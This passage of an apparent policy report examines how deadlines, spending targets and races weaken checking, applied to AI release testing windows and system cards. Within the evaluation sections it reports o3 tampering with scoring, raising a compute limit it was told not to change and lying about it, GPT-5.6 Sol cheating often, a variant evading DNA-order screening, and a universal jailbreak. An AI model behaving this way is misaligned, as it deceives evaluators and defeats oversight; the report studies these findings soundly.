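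Drug reviewers mostly examine trials that others have finished, whereas AI evaluators run many of their own tests and can ask engineers to change the model. An extra week may therefore be worth more to AI evaluators, who can use it to get faults fixed as well as to find them. Economists can measure small changes in the quality of patent examiners' work because examiners repeat a similar task hundreds of times. Such changes are probably harder to measure for AI releases, since a developer releases far fewer models and each may fail in a new way.

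For these reasons, the direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to AI than their size. Having less time for each case, or more fear of losing a race, usually led people to check less carefully, including trained professionals. But a 20% increase in adverse reports is no basis for predicting a 20% increase in AI defects.

| Setting | Target or pressure | Comparison | Effect | Closeness to an AI release |
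|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approvals (Carpenter and colleagues) | Legal deadline of six or ten months | Drugs approved just before the deadline and at other times | More safety problems later, but disputed | Moderate: the date is public and harm appears late, but the reviewer doesn't sell the product |
| Drug approvals in several countries (Cohen and colleagues) | Informal deadline at the end of the year or month | Drugs for the same disease approved in the same year | About 20% more adverse reports for December drugs | Moderate, for the same reasons |
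| Patent applications (Frakes and Wasserman) | Fewer hours per application | The same examiner before and after a promotion | Grant rate up by 10 to 19 percentage points when time is halved | Fairly close to a shortened test window, if the model ships unless someone finds a problem |
| Patent quotas (Frakes and Wasserman) | Daily bonuses added to two-week quotas | Before and after the 2011 reform | More even work and shorter waits, with no loss of accuracy | Limited: examiners can correct a hurried review in a later round |
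| Soviet factories (Berliner) | Output plan | None: interviews and Soviet publications | A rush before the deadline and lower quality | Distant: customers had few alternatives |
| Protein structures (Hill and Stein) | Publishing before a rival | Scientists with less reason to be first | More than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations lower in quality | Close to a race between developers, but errors rarely harm the public directly |
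| Vehicle inspection (Bennett and colleagues) | Keeping customers who want to pass | Stations with more and fewer competitors | Higher pass rates | Close for outside evaluators whom developers choose and pay |
| English hospitals (Gaynor and colleagues) | Attracting patients at a fixed price | Areas with more and less competition, before and after the reform | Fewer deaths at the same cost | Close only for faults that customers can recognise and want to avoid |

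## Targets for spending compute and tokens

Companies and governments also set spending goals, which affect quality less directly than deadlines do. A token quota sets the minimum amount that staff are expected to use AI tools, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes) or their cost. A purchase commitment obliges a developer to pay for a set amount of computing capacity. Governments set capacity targets for data centres in their countries. Developers can reserve computing power for safety work, which should improve their checks if they use it as planned.

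| Target | How it could lower quality | How it could raise quality |
|---|---|---|
| Token quota | Staff produce more AI-written code than their colleagues can review | Staff learn to use tools that also write tests and find bugs |
| Purchase commitment | The developer needs revenue to pay the bill, so a late release costs more | Evaluators can use spare capacity that the developer has already paid for |
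| Government capacity target | Builders finish data centres that don't suit the work people need done | More capacity leaves more room for testing |
| Compute reserved for safety | The developer relabels ordinary work to reach the target | Safety teams don't have to compete with product teams for computing power |

### Money that expires in September

The best causal evidence on spending targets comes from US federal agencies, most of which lose any money they haven't committed by 30 September, the end of the financial year. An agency holds some money back in case of emergencies. If none occurs, it has to spend that money quickly, and even a poor project is worth more to the agency than money it is about to lose.

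Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this reasoning on 14.6 million federal purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies did 8.7% of their spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that every 30 September at 9 p.m., when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast, he got a call asking whether he could use any money in the three hours he had left.

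A surge in spending doesn't have to mean worse purchases, because agencies can plan for it. Liebman and Mahoney measured quality with official 0-to-10 ratings of 686 large IT projects, which had a total planned cost of $130 billion. The ratings combine cost, schedule and the judgement of the agency's chief information officer. Money committed in the last week of the year went to projects that scored about one point lower on average. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high as in the rest of the year, depending on which other factors the comparison accounted for.

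Those odds give expensive projects more weight, and the difference is smaller without that weighting. In the last week, 48.7% of the money committed went to projects rated below the middle band, against 8.6% in the rest of the year. Counting each project once, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%. The sample has only about 96 last-week projects, so 10.6% is about ten of them, and a few very large, badly rated projects account for much of the weighted gap. Still, ratings were also lower in the last week in a comparison that ignores project size (p = 0.02).

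The gap comes from the chief information officers' judgement, because the cost and punctuality ratings did not differ significantly. Agencies can reset a milestone after missing it, so the officers may have noticed problems that the other two ratings did not show. They may also have been biased against projects from the September rush. But officers who had joined the agency recently, and were less likely to remember when a project began, gave last-week projects similarly low ratings.

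Liebman and Mahoney could identify the contracting office for about 40% of the projects, and the drop was about as large when they compared projects from the same office. This suggests that the drop isn't just due to the worst offices leaving everything until September. Their sample leaves out projects that agencies had already finished or cancelled. This probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, since agencies are likely to cancel the worst of the late projects and finish the best of the early ones.

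An expiring budget could lower quality because agencies save their least useful projects for the end of the year, or because officials have too little time to prepare each contract. In the last week of the year, the share of contracts open to competition that attracted only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%, which is some evidence of hurry. Only hurried contracting resembles a shortened safety test in AI development. A developer that uses up its budget on a pointless training run has wasted money, but it hasn't released anything unsafe.

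### Letting agencies keep what they save

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has had permission to carry unused money over into a fund for IT and similar projects. It did 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other spending. Other agencies did 12.1% of their IT spending that week and 8.5% of their other spending. From these differences, Liebman and Mahoney estimate that rollover cut the last week's share of IT spending by 9.5 percentage points.

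The evidence that rollover improves quality is much weaker. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week, and it happened to be the department's best.

Liebman and Mahoney also simulated rollover for all agencies and found that Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13% and still get the same value. Extending the deadline by one month would bring 41% of this gain, two months 66% and four months 90%. The rush wouldn't move to the new deadline, because by then the agency would have its next budget to cover emergencies and could spend the old money without hurry.

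Rollover fails if Congress takes the savings back by cutting the next budget. Agencies that expect this will spend everything in September, as before. But in the simulation, even a 25% chance of keeping the money was enough to produce more than half of the gain. Liebman and Mahoney also concede that an expiring budget may lead agencies to go ahead with useful projects that would otherwise languish.

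An AI developer could reduce two problems by letting its safety team carry unused computing hours into the next quarter. If the hours expire, the team has a reason to run low-value tests in the last week of the quarter, and it may have none to spare when a new model needs unusually close examination.

### Token quotas and leaderboards

In early 2026, several technology companies began to treat heavy use of AI as a sign of a productive employee. Staff called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026).

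In first-hand reporting for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely found that a widget at Salesforce showed engineers how much they had spent on AI and the minimum the company expected. The monthly minimum was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, two AI coding tools. Engineers could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. Some reached the target by asking the tools for software that had nothing to do with their jobs.

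A Microsoft engineer worried about job security told Gergely about similar tricks. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features that nobody planned to use, and gave it tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of the top 250 users among more than 85,000 staff. They used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would have cost $900 million at list prices, although Meta presumably pays less. One Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted records of this activity to train its next coding model.

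Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week and ranked staff by token use, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation. Some employees responded by automating unnecessary tasks with MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, as Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) also reported. Officially, the figures didn't count in performance reviews, but one employee said managers were looking at them. Meta did count AI use in reviews, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

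Staff with a token quota don't need to lie, unlike the students who missed their goal in Schweitzer's word game. They really do use the tokens, so an audit of the totals would find nothing wrong.

Most of these companies changed their approach within months. The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* describes new limits at Meta and Uber, and its *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* covers Amazon's new guidelines. Moore's (2026) *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* reports limits at Microsoft.

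| Company | Earlier practice | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Leaderboard built by an employee; AI use counted in reviews | Leaderboard taken down in April 2026; limits on use announced later |
| Amazon | Weekly use target for developers; leaderboard | Leaderboard closed in May; guidelines against chasing token counts published in October, but no caps |
| Microsoft | Leaderboard and dashboards | Guidance against tokenmaxxing and new limits by August |
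| Salesforce | Minimum monthly spending | Tracks "agentic work units", which are supposed to measure output |
| Uber | Spent its AI budget for 2026 in about four months | Monthly cap of $1,500 per employee |
| Shopify | Leaderboard from 2025 | Renamed it a "usage dashboard"; cuts off sudden spikes in spending |

The usual reason was cost. Amazon went a little further in its guidelines, warning that targets for token use can also make software more complex, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Complex software is harder to test, so the warning comes close to an admission that the targets can reduce quality, though it doesn't measure the effect.

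One of Amazon's new measures is "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to live software, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. It is harder to inflate than a token count, but a manager who rewards launches faces the multitask problem again. Many other companies still count tokens. In a LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI this way, and 57% thought it was an ineffective guide to real value.

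Direct evidence that token quotas led to defects is weak. A Meta engineer told Gergely that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages, and that the person who wrote one change appeared to care more about volume than quality. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't establish that the leaderboard was responsible. Much of what staff did to inflate their figures could not have hurt customers, because they threw the results away. A quota becomes dangerous when the extra code goes into a product and reviewers can't keep up.

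### Doubling the number of code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company where a great deal of extra code did go into the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The target was for output, not tokens, though the company let engineers spend as much as they liked on AI tools.

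The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers went from averaging 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while output rose 1.7 times.

The announcement itself seems to have had little effect. Output rose by about 10% after that date in a comparison that separates the announcement's effect from that of using AI. Most of the growth came as developers started using the tools and then used them more. His and his colleagues' main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, but developers chose when to start using it, so the exact figure is uncertain.

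The share of pull requests that engineers merged slipped from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that quality held up. However, the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the review process has changed. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. Over roughly the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

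Users can also get more bad changes while the revert rate holds steady. If a company doubles its output and the same proportion is bad, they get twice as many. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, all pull requests by 1.8, and bug fixes by 2.6. Engineers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI had introduced, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. In one reassuring check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

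He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out some harm. Reverts don't capture defects that nobody has noticed yet or show how hard the code will be to maintain. Other studies they cite have mixed results. One found that an AI coding tool sped up open-source projects temporarily but had a longer-lasting effect on their complexity, which increased. A controlled experiment found that AI-assisted code was no harder for later developers to maintain. These studies examine AI-assisted code regardless of whether developers had a quota.

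The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the decline in human review. That decline changed how code was checked, but the target may not have caused it. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which could have happened at any company whose engineers adopted AI tools. A fair test would compare the company with a similar one that had the same tools but no target. It would also measure how good the AI reviewers were, since they may catch some faults that tired humans miss.

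*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by a human other than the author. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code on AI-written pull requests. These figures do not measure the effect of a compute or token quota.

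### Contracts for computing capacity

Purchase commitments involve far larger sums. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The previous month, OpenAI and Nvidia had announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres. A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to withdraw, so adding the two deals together would overstate what OpenAI was bound to pay.

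A bill that a company must pay whenever it releases shouldn't by itself change the best release date. In the invented example with no rival, a week's delay costs $5 million and the best test length is 3.6 weeks. If the company also owes $50 million for computing capacity, it owes that whether it ships in week two or week four, so the best test length is still 3.6 weeks.

The commitment matters if the company needs income from the new model to pay the bill. Suppose each week of delay forces it to borrow, which costs an extra $2 million. The best test length then falls to 2.9 weeks, and the residual defect risk rises from 5% to 7%. If a late payment could bankrupt the company, the effect would be much larger, similar to that of a heavy penalty for missing a launch date.

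When a developer has already paid for compute that would otherwise go unused, evaluators can also use it at almost no extra cost to run automated tests they couldn't normally afford. Spare compute helps less with red-teaming, which mostly needs experts' time.

Neither of the 2025 announcements made the spending depend on when OpenAI released a model or whether the model passed a safety test. The claim that such commitments lead to early releases is therefore inferred from the incentive. A board paper citing an approaching payment as the reason for keeping a launch date would be much better evidence. Developers have also paused training runs while owing large sums for computing power, so these contracts leave them some freedom to wait.

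### Data centres built to a national plan

In 2023, China's government published a plan to raise the country's computing capacity to more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion calculations a second) by 2025. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the new data centres stood unused, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were idle. Some of the centres were in remote regions with cheap electricity. Such places can suit training models but are less suitable for answering users' requests, which need a quick response.

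The national target is at most partly to blame for this. Local governments wanted investment, private investors expected a boom, and demand moved from training models to running them. Still, the reports show how a country can increase its measured capacity without getting capacity that people want to use, much as Soviet factories met their quotas with poor goods.

Linking idle data centres to unreliable AI systems would require evidence that unsuitable equipment, or pressure to use it, led a developer to release a worse model.

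### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to lead alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had already dissolved the team when Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

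The wording of the pledge makes it hard to prove that OpenAI broke it. The 20% applied to computing power secured by July 2023, so the amount didn't have to grow with the company. The pledge set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could in theory have left most of the work until near the end of the four years, in July 2027. But a team that can't get computing power in its first year can't do the research that later work depends on. The reported refusals are also evidence that other uses took priority.

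Alignment research is different from pre-release testing, so we can't infer from the pledge whether any particular release gate suffered. A shortage of computing power for evaluators would affect testing more directly. Suppose that, in the invented example, the shortage halves the rate at which testing removes risk. If the release date stays at 3.6 weeks, the residual risk rises from 5% to 12%. Even if the company can move the date, the best test takes 4.4 weeks and leaves a 10% risk of shipping with a serious defect, twice the original risk.

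A developer could also meet a spending target for safety by counting work it would have done anyway, such as training a model to follow customers' instructions. Outsiders would learn more if the developer published how much computing power its safety teams asked for and how much they got.

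## The public record of AI release schedules and safety testing

AI developers' announcements show how quickly one model release follows another, and some outside evaluators say how long they had to test the models. These records are much weaker evidence on whether shorter tests let more defects through.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from more than 50 tests of ability, for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for 100 days. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, counts 17 leaders from February 2024 through June 2026, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

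Delaying a release takes away a larger share of a short lead than of a long one. If rivals' release dates had stayed the same, two more weeks of testing would have cut GPT-4's time in the lead by about 4%. The same delay would cut a seven-week lead by 29%. This is the preemption effect from the race models, although leading an index isn't the same as earning money from customers.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", a count that somewhat exaggerates the rivalry. Judging by Epoch's dates, the lead stayed with OpenAI in at least three of those cases, when o1 overtook o1-mini, GPT-5 overtook o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5. Epoch also treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a new lead. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 missed the lead by 0.3 points, although the margin of error on each score was several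 points.

Epoch's release dates, with those on OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), give the gaps between successive models in each company's main series:

| Series | Period | Average gap | Shortest gap | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's numbered GPT models, without coding versions | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 65 days | 28 days | 98 days |
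| Anthropic's Claude Opus | Opus 4 (May 2025) to Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 74 days | 42 days | 111 days |
| Google's Gemini Pro | The June 2025 version of 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 124 days | 93 days | 154 days |

Anthropic had taken nearly 15 months to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, though it released smaller models in between.

A short gap between releases doesn't prove that testing was brief. GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, but OpenAI probably had much longer than that to build and test it, because companies can develop several models at once. The gap is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored about the same on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.2 scored almost four points higher than GPT-5.1.

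### Days with o3, months with GPT-4

The contrast between o3 and GPT-4 comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which covered both OpenAI's staff and outside groups. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) reported that testers had under a week for o3 and quoted one who called the change "reckless".

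Windows Central reported that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. This is some evidence that a few days of testing would have missed a serious problem in that model. It is weaker evidence about o3, because evaluators of a later model can build on earlier evaluators' tests and knowledge.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". But automation helps less with exploratory testing, where evaluators don't yet know what to ask, and that may be what took two months with GPT-4.

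METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, worked on o3 and its smaller companion, o4-mini, for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the models. It evaluated earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. The newspaper's sources could still be right about a testing window of under a week, because OpenAI gave different groups access to different versions, and the tester who called the change reckless was working on the full version of o3.

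The dispute was partly about the use of checkpoints. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a test of an earlier version may miss a defect in the released one or find a defect that engineers have since removed. OpenAI says in its card that outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it doesn't say how many days they had with each.

METR said it had tested o3 only briefly and with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would bring out better performance, so its scores were closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the model could do.

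Even so, the evaluators found serious faults. In METR's tests, o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts. On one task, where it had to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o3 a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and lied about it when an administrator asked.

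OpenAI published these findings and released o3. METR didn't think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk, and Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such scheming was unlikely. OpenAI already knew about these faults, so it didn't need longer testing to discover them. More time before the launch might have allowed its engineers to fix them, but that is a different argument from the one that short testing misses defects.

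### How much of a window evaluators can use

METR's dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, shows how testing time can shrink even if the release date does not move. METR evaluated the model over two weeks. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations.

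METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. All the results in the published version date from after the warning about the bug, except those METR labels as coming from an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days after the warning to produce its draft and roughly six days in total to collect the later results, less than half of the official two weeks.

METR could not complete a like-for-like comparison with other agent software that might have improved the model's performance. It also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, for example that the company had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide its reasoning. METR still judged the risk to be low. The model was only a modest improvement on GPT-5, so METR probably learned more in six days than it would have with an entirely new system.

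Evaluators also need time to check that the problems they find have been fixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent six hours attacking its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration to verify this.

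The six hours measure how much work the experts needed, not how long AISI had access. A technical problem, rather than the launch date, may also have prevented the second test. The case still shows that a test window should be long enough for evaluators to find a fault, engineers to repair it, and evaluators to test again. If the window ends when the first fault is found, the public has only the developer's word that the repair worked.

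### More access but fewer dates

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was giving some evaluators more access to its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released as a preview in June, the company gave METR (2026) the final version, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw reasoning text the model produces before it answers. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved during internal use.

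The kind of access evaluators get can matter as much as the number of days they have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of a launch candidate and the railfree variant. The railfree variant found a way to evade certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice. Evaluators may never see such an ability in a model that refuses dangerous requests, however long they test it.

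METR's report lists the access it received but not how long that access lasted. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening its protections. That is longer than the few days reported for o3, but it covers OpenAI's own work on safeguards, while the o3 reports concerned how long staff and outside groups had for evaluation.

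METR could not obtain a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the model cheated so often. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
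| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tests |

To settle which figure was right, METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and more long tasks to replace the attempts it had to discard. Another week of the same tests would not have settled it. METR relied partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

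Some questions also need to be investigated earlier than the last weeks before a launch. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 could provide this access, which would make the length of the final test window less important.

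### Late and corrected system cards

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as breaking commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

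Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments, and that it would publish a detailed technical report once the finished models were generally available. Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

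Google's explanation depends on what counts as a release. The company appeared to publish the longer report in late June, which Fortune described as months after the full version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Epoch dates the version it lists as "Jun 2025" to 17 June, which would make the report less than two weeks late. But people had been using the model since March, and a fault could harm them whether or not Google called it experimental.

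In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, of a breach of trust over its delay in reporting safety tests. Google answered that AISI and other outside testers had checked the model, but this did not address the lawmakers' complaint about when it reported the tests. The timing of a model card does not show how carefully the model was tested.

In the April version of the model card, Google said it would publish further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one soon. By 9 May, it had also replaced this sentence with a statement that it might update model cards from time to time. Google may still have intended to publish the reports, but the new version no longer committed it to a schedule.

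OpenAI published system cards on the same day as both of its flagship launches in the summer of 2026. The GPT-5.6 card is dated 26 June, the day of the preview, and the GPT-6 Astra card is dated 3 September, the day of the release. Two cards published on time by one company aren't enough to show that the industry has stopped reporting late.

The Astra card also needed corrections. Six days after the release, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model and added to its account of their limitations. Thirteen days later, it corrected health-related scores because it had misconfigured the original test. Such corrections benefit the public, and a company that publishes none is not necessarily more careful. But anyone who chose the model in its first two weeks because of those health scores relied on incorrect figures.

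### Nine releases from 2023 to 2026

METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. For GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint one week before the release. The table adds these two older evaluations to the cases above. A dash marks missing data, which the developer or an evaluator may have published elsewhere.

| Release | Days since predecessor | Outside evaluators' access | System card on release day? | Limits that evaluators stated |
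|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | — | Up to six months | — | — |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 122 (GPT-4o) | — | — | METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | — | One week for METR, with an earlier checkpoint | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | — | — | No, about three weeks late | — |
| o3, April 2025 | 120 (o1) | 15 days for METR, with earlier checkpoints; reportedly under a week for others | Unclear | METR had little time and used simple agent software |
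| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 60 to 76 (GPT-5-Codex) | Two weeks for METR, about six days of them after the warning of a bug | — | METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 49 (GPT-5.4) | — | — | AISI could not verify the final safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 64 (GPT-5.5) | METR gives no length | Yes, for the preview | METR had no robust measurement of the model's abilities |
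| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 69 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | — | Yes, with later corrections | — |

The publication date of OpenAI's o3 system card is unclear. The company's website lists it as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model's release, and the company added a section to the card on 24 April 2025, eight days after the release.

The known testing windows fell sharply from six months for GPT-4, then stayed between about one and two weeks for the models of 2025. The table has no figure for any model released in 2026, and the GPT-4 figure may describe different testers doing different work from METR's. These figures therefore don't establish that testing is about to disappear.

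Eight of the nine models come from OpenAI, largely because of how much its evaluators have published, so the count is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with other developers. A company that gave outsiders no access would not appear in the count, because it would have no testing window to report.

### The data needed to link test time to failures

To find out whether shorter testing windows lead to more failures, a researcher would need to know how long evaluators had with each checkpoint, including the final one, and which planned tests they dropped. The researcher would also need a list of the defects users later encountered, with the severity of each, the exact model version, and whether the developer had found it before launch, as OpenAI had with o3's cheating.

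Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, can provide data on some failures, but they have the same weaknesses as the drug reports that Cohen and colleagues used. To adjust for a product's popularity, a study of AI would need to know how many people used each version and what they used it for. Company safety indices, which grade developers on their policies and practices, are even less suitable because a single grade for a company can't distinguish its hurried releases from its careful ones.

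Serious defects may also be too rare for a simple comparison. In the invented example from the stopping rule, shipping at week two leaves an 11% risk of a serious defect, and testing for 3.6 weeks leaves 5%. A study would need about 320 releases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI made six releases in its main series in the 13 months after GPT-5. Even a comparison between 3.6 weeks of testing and none would need about 35 releases of each kind.

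Researchers could count smaller and more frequent defects instead. They could also have evaluators keep testing a model under the original plan for several months after its release, and record what they find that the first test missed. This would directly measure the value of more testing time. Technical accidents might help as well. METR lost about a week to a bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that probably had little to do with how dangerous the model was, much as a promotion cuts a patent examiner's hours without making the applications harder.

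Without such a design, changes over time are easy to misread, because models became more capable in the same years as releases became more frequent. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software, which may be because more capable models find more ways to cheat. The high rate does not show that hurried testing missed the cheating, since METR detected it during the test.

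A shorter testing period can be misleading, because better automated tests can save time without making the product less safe. More journalists and researchers are also searching for faults, which makes newer models look worse.

Staged access makes it hard to say when the test window ended. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it planned a general release in the following weeks. A fault that these partners found would count as a failure after release if the test window ended when their access began on 26 June, but as a successful test if it ended at general availability.

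Developers influence which results become public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the review didn't change any of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block those that depended on non-public information. A list of releases also leaves out the models that companies held back in 2026, which may include the clearest cases of a check that worked.

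## Case reports and insiders' accounts of AI releases under time pressure

Release dates and system cards rarely show why a test was short. People who worked on the release sometimes know, and a few have told reporters. Four cases are detailed enough to compare with the four links: a target existed, the target changed a check, a defect shipped, and more time would have caught the defect. Three of the cases come from OpenAI. The fourth is a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving car that Uber was testing. Federal investigators spent 20 months examining the crash.

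### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply its preparedness tests, which look for catastrophic dangers such as help with making biological weapons. Three people told the Washington Post that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush those tests because OpenAI's leaders had already set a launch date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The Sun Journal, which carried the story, reports that testers did the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees.

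A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

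Both sides agree that there was a launch date and that the testing schedule was tight, but they dispute whether this made the tests worse. Nobody in the story names a test that evaluators skipped or cut short.

The preparedness team had tried to make up for the short week in advance. It spent a few weeks on dry runs so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived, and it booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. These were sensible ways to fit more testing into fewer days, but people still had to review all the results, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse them.

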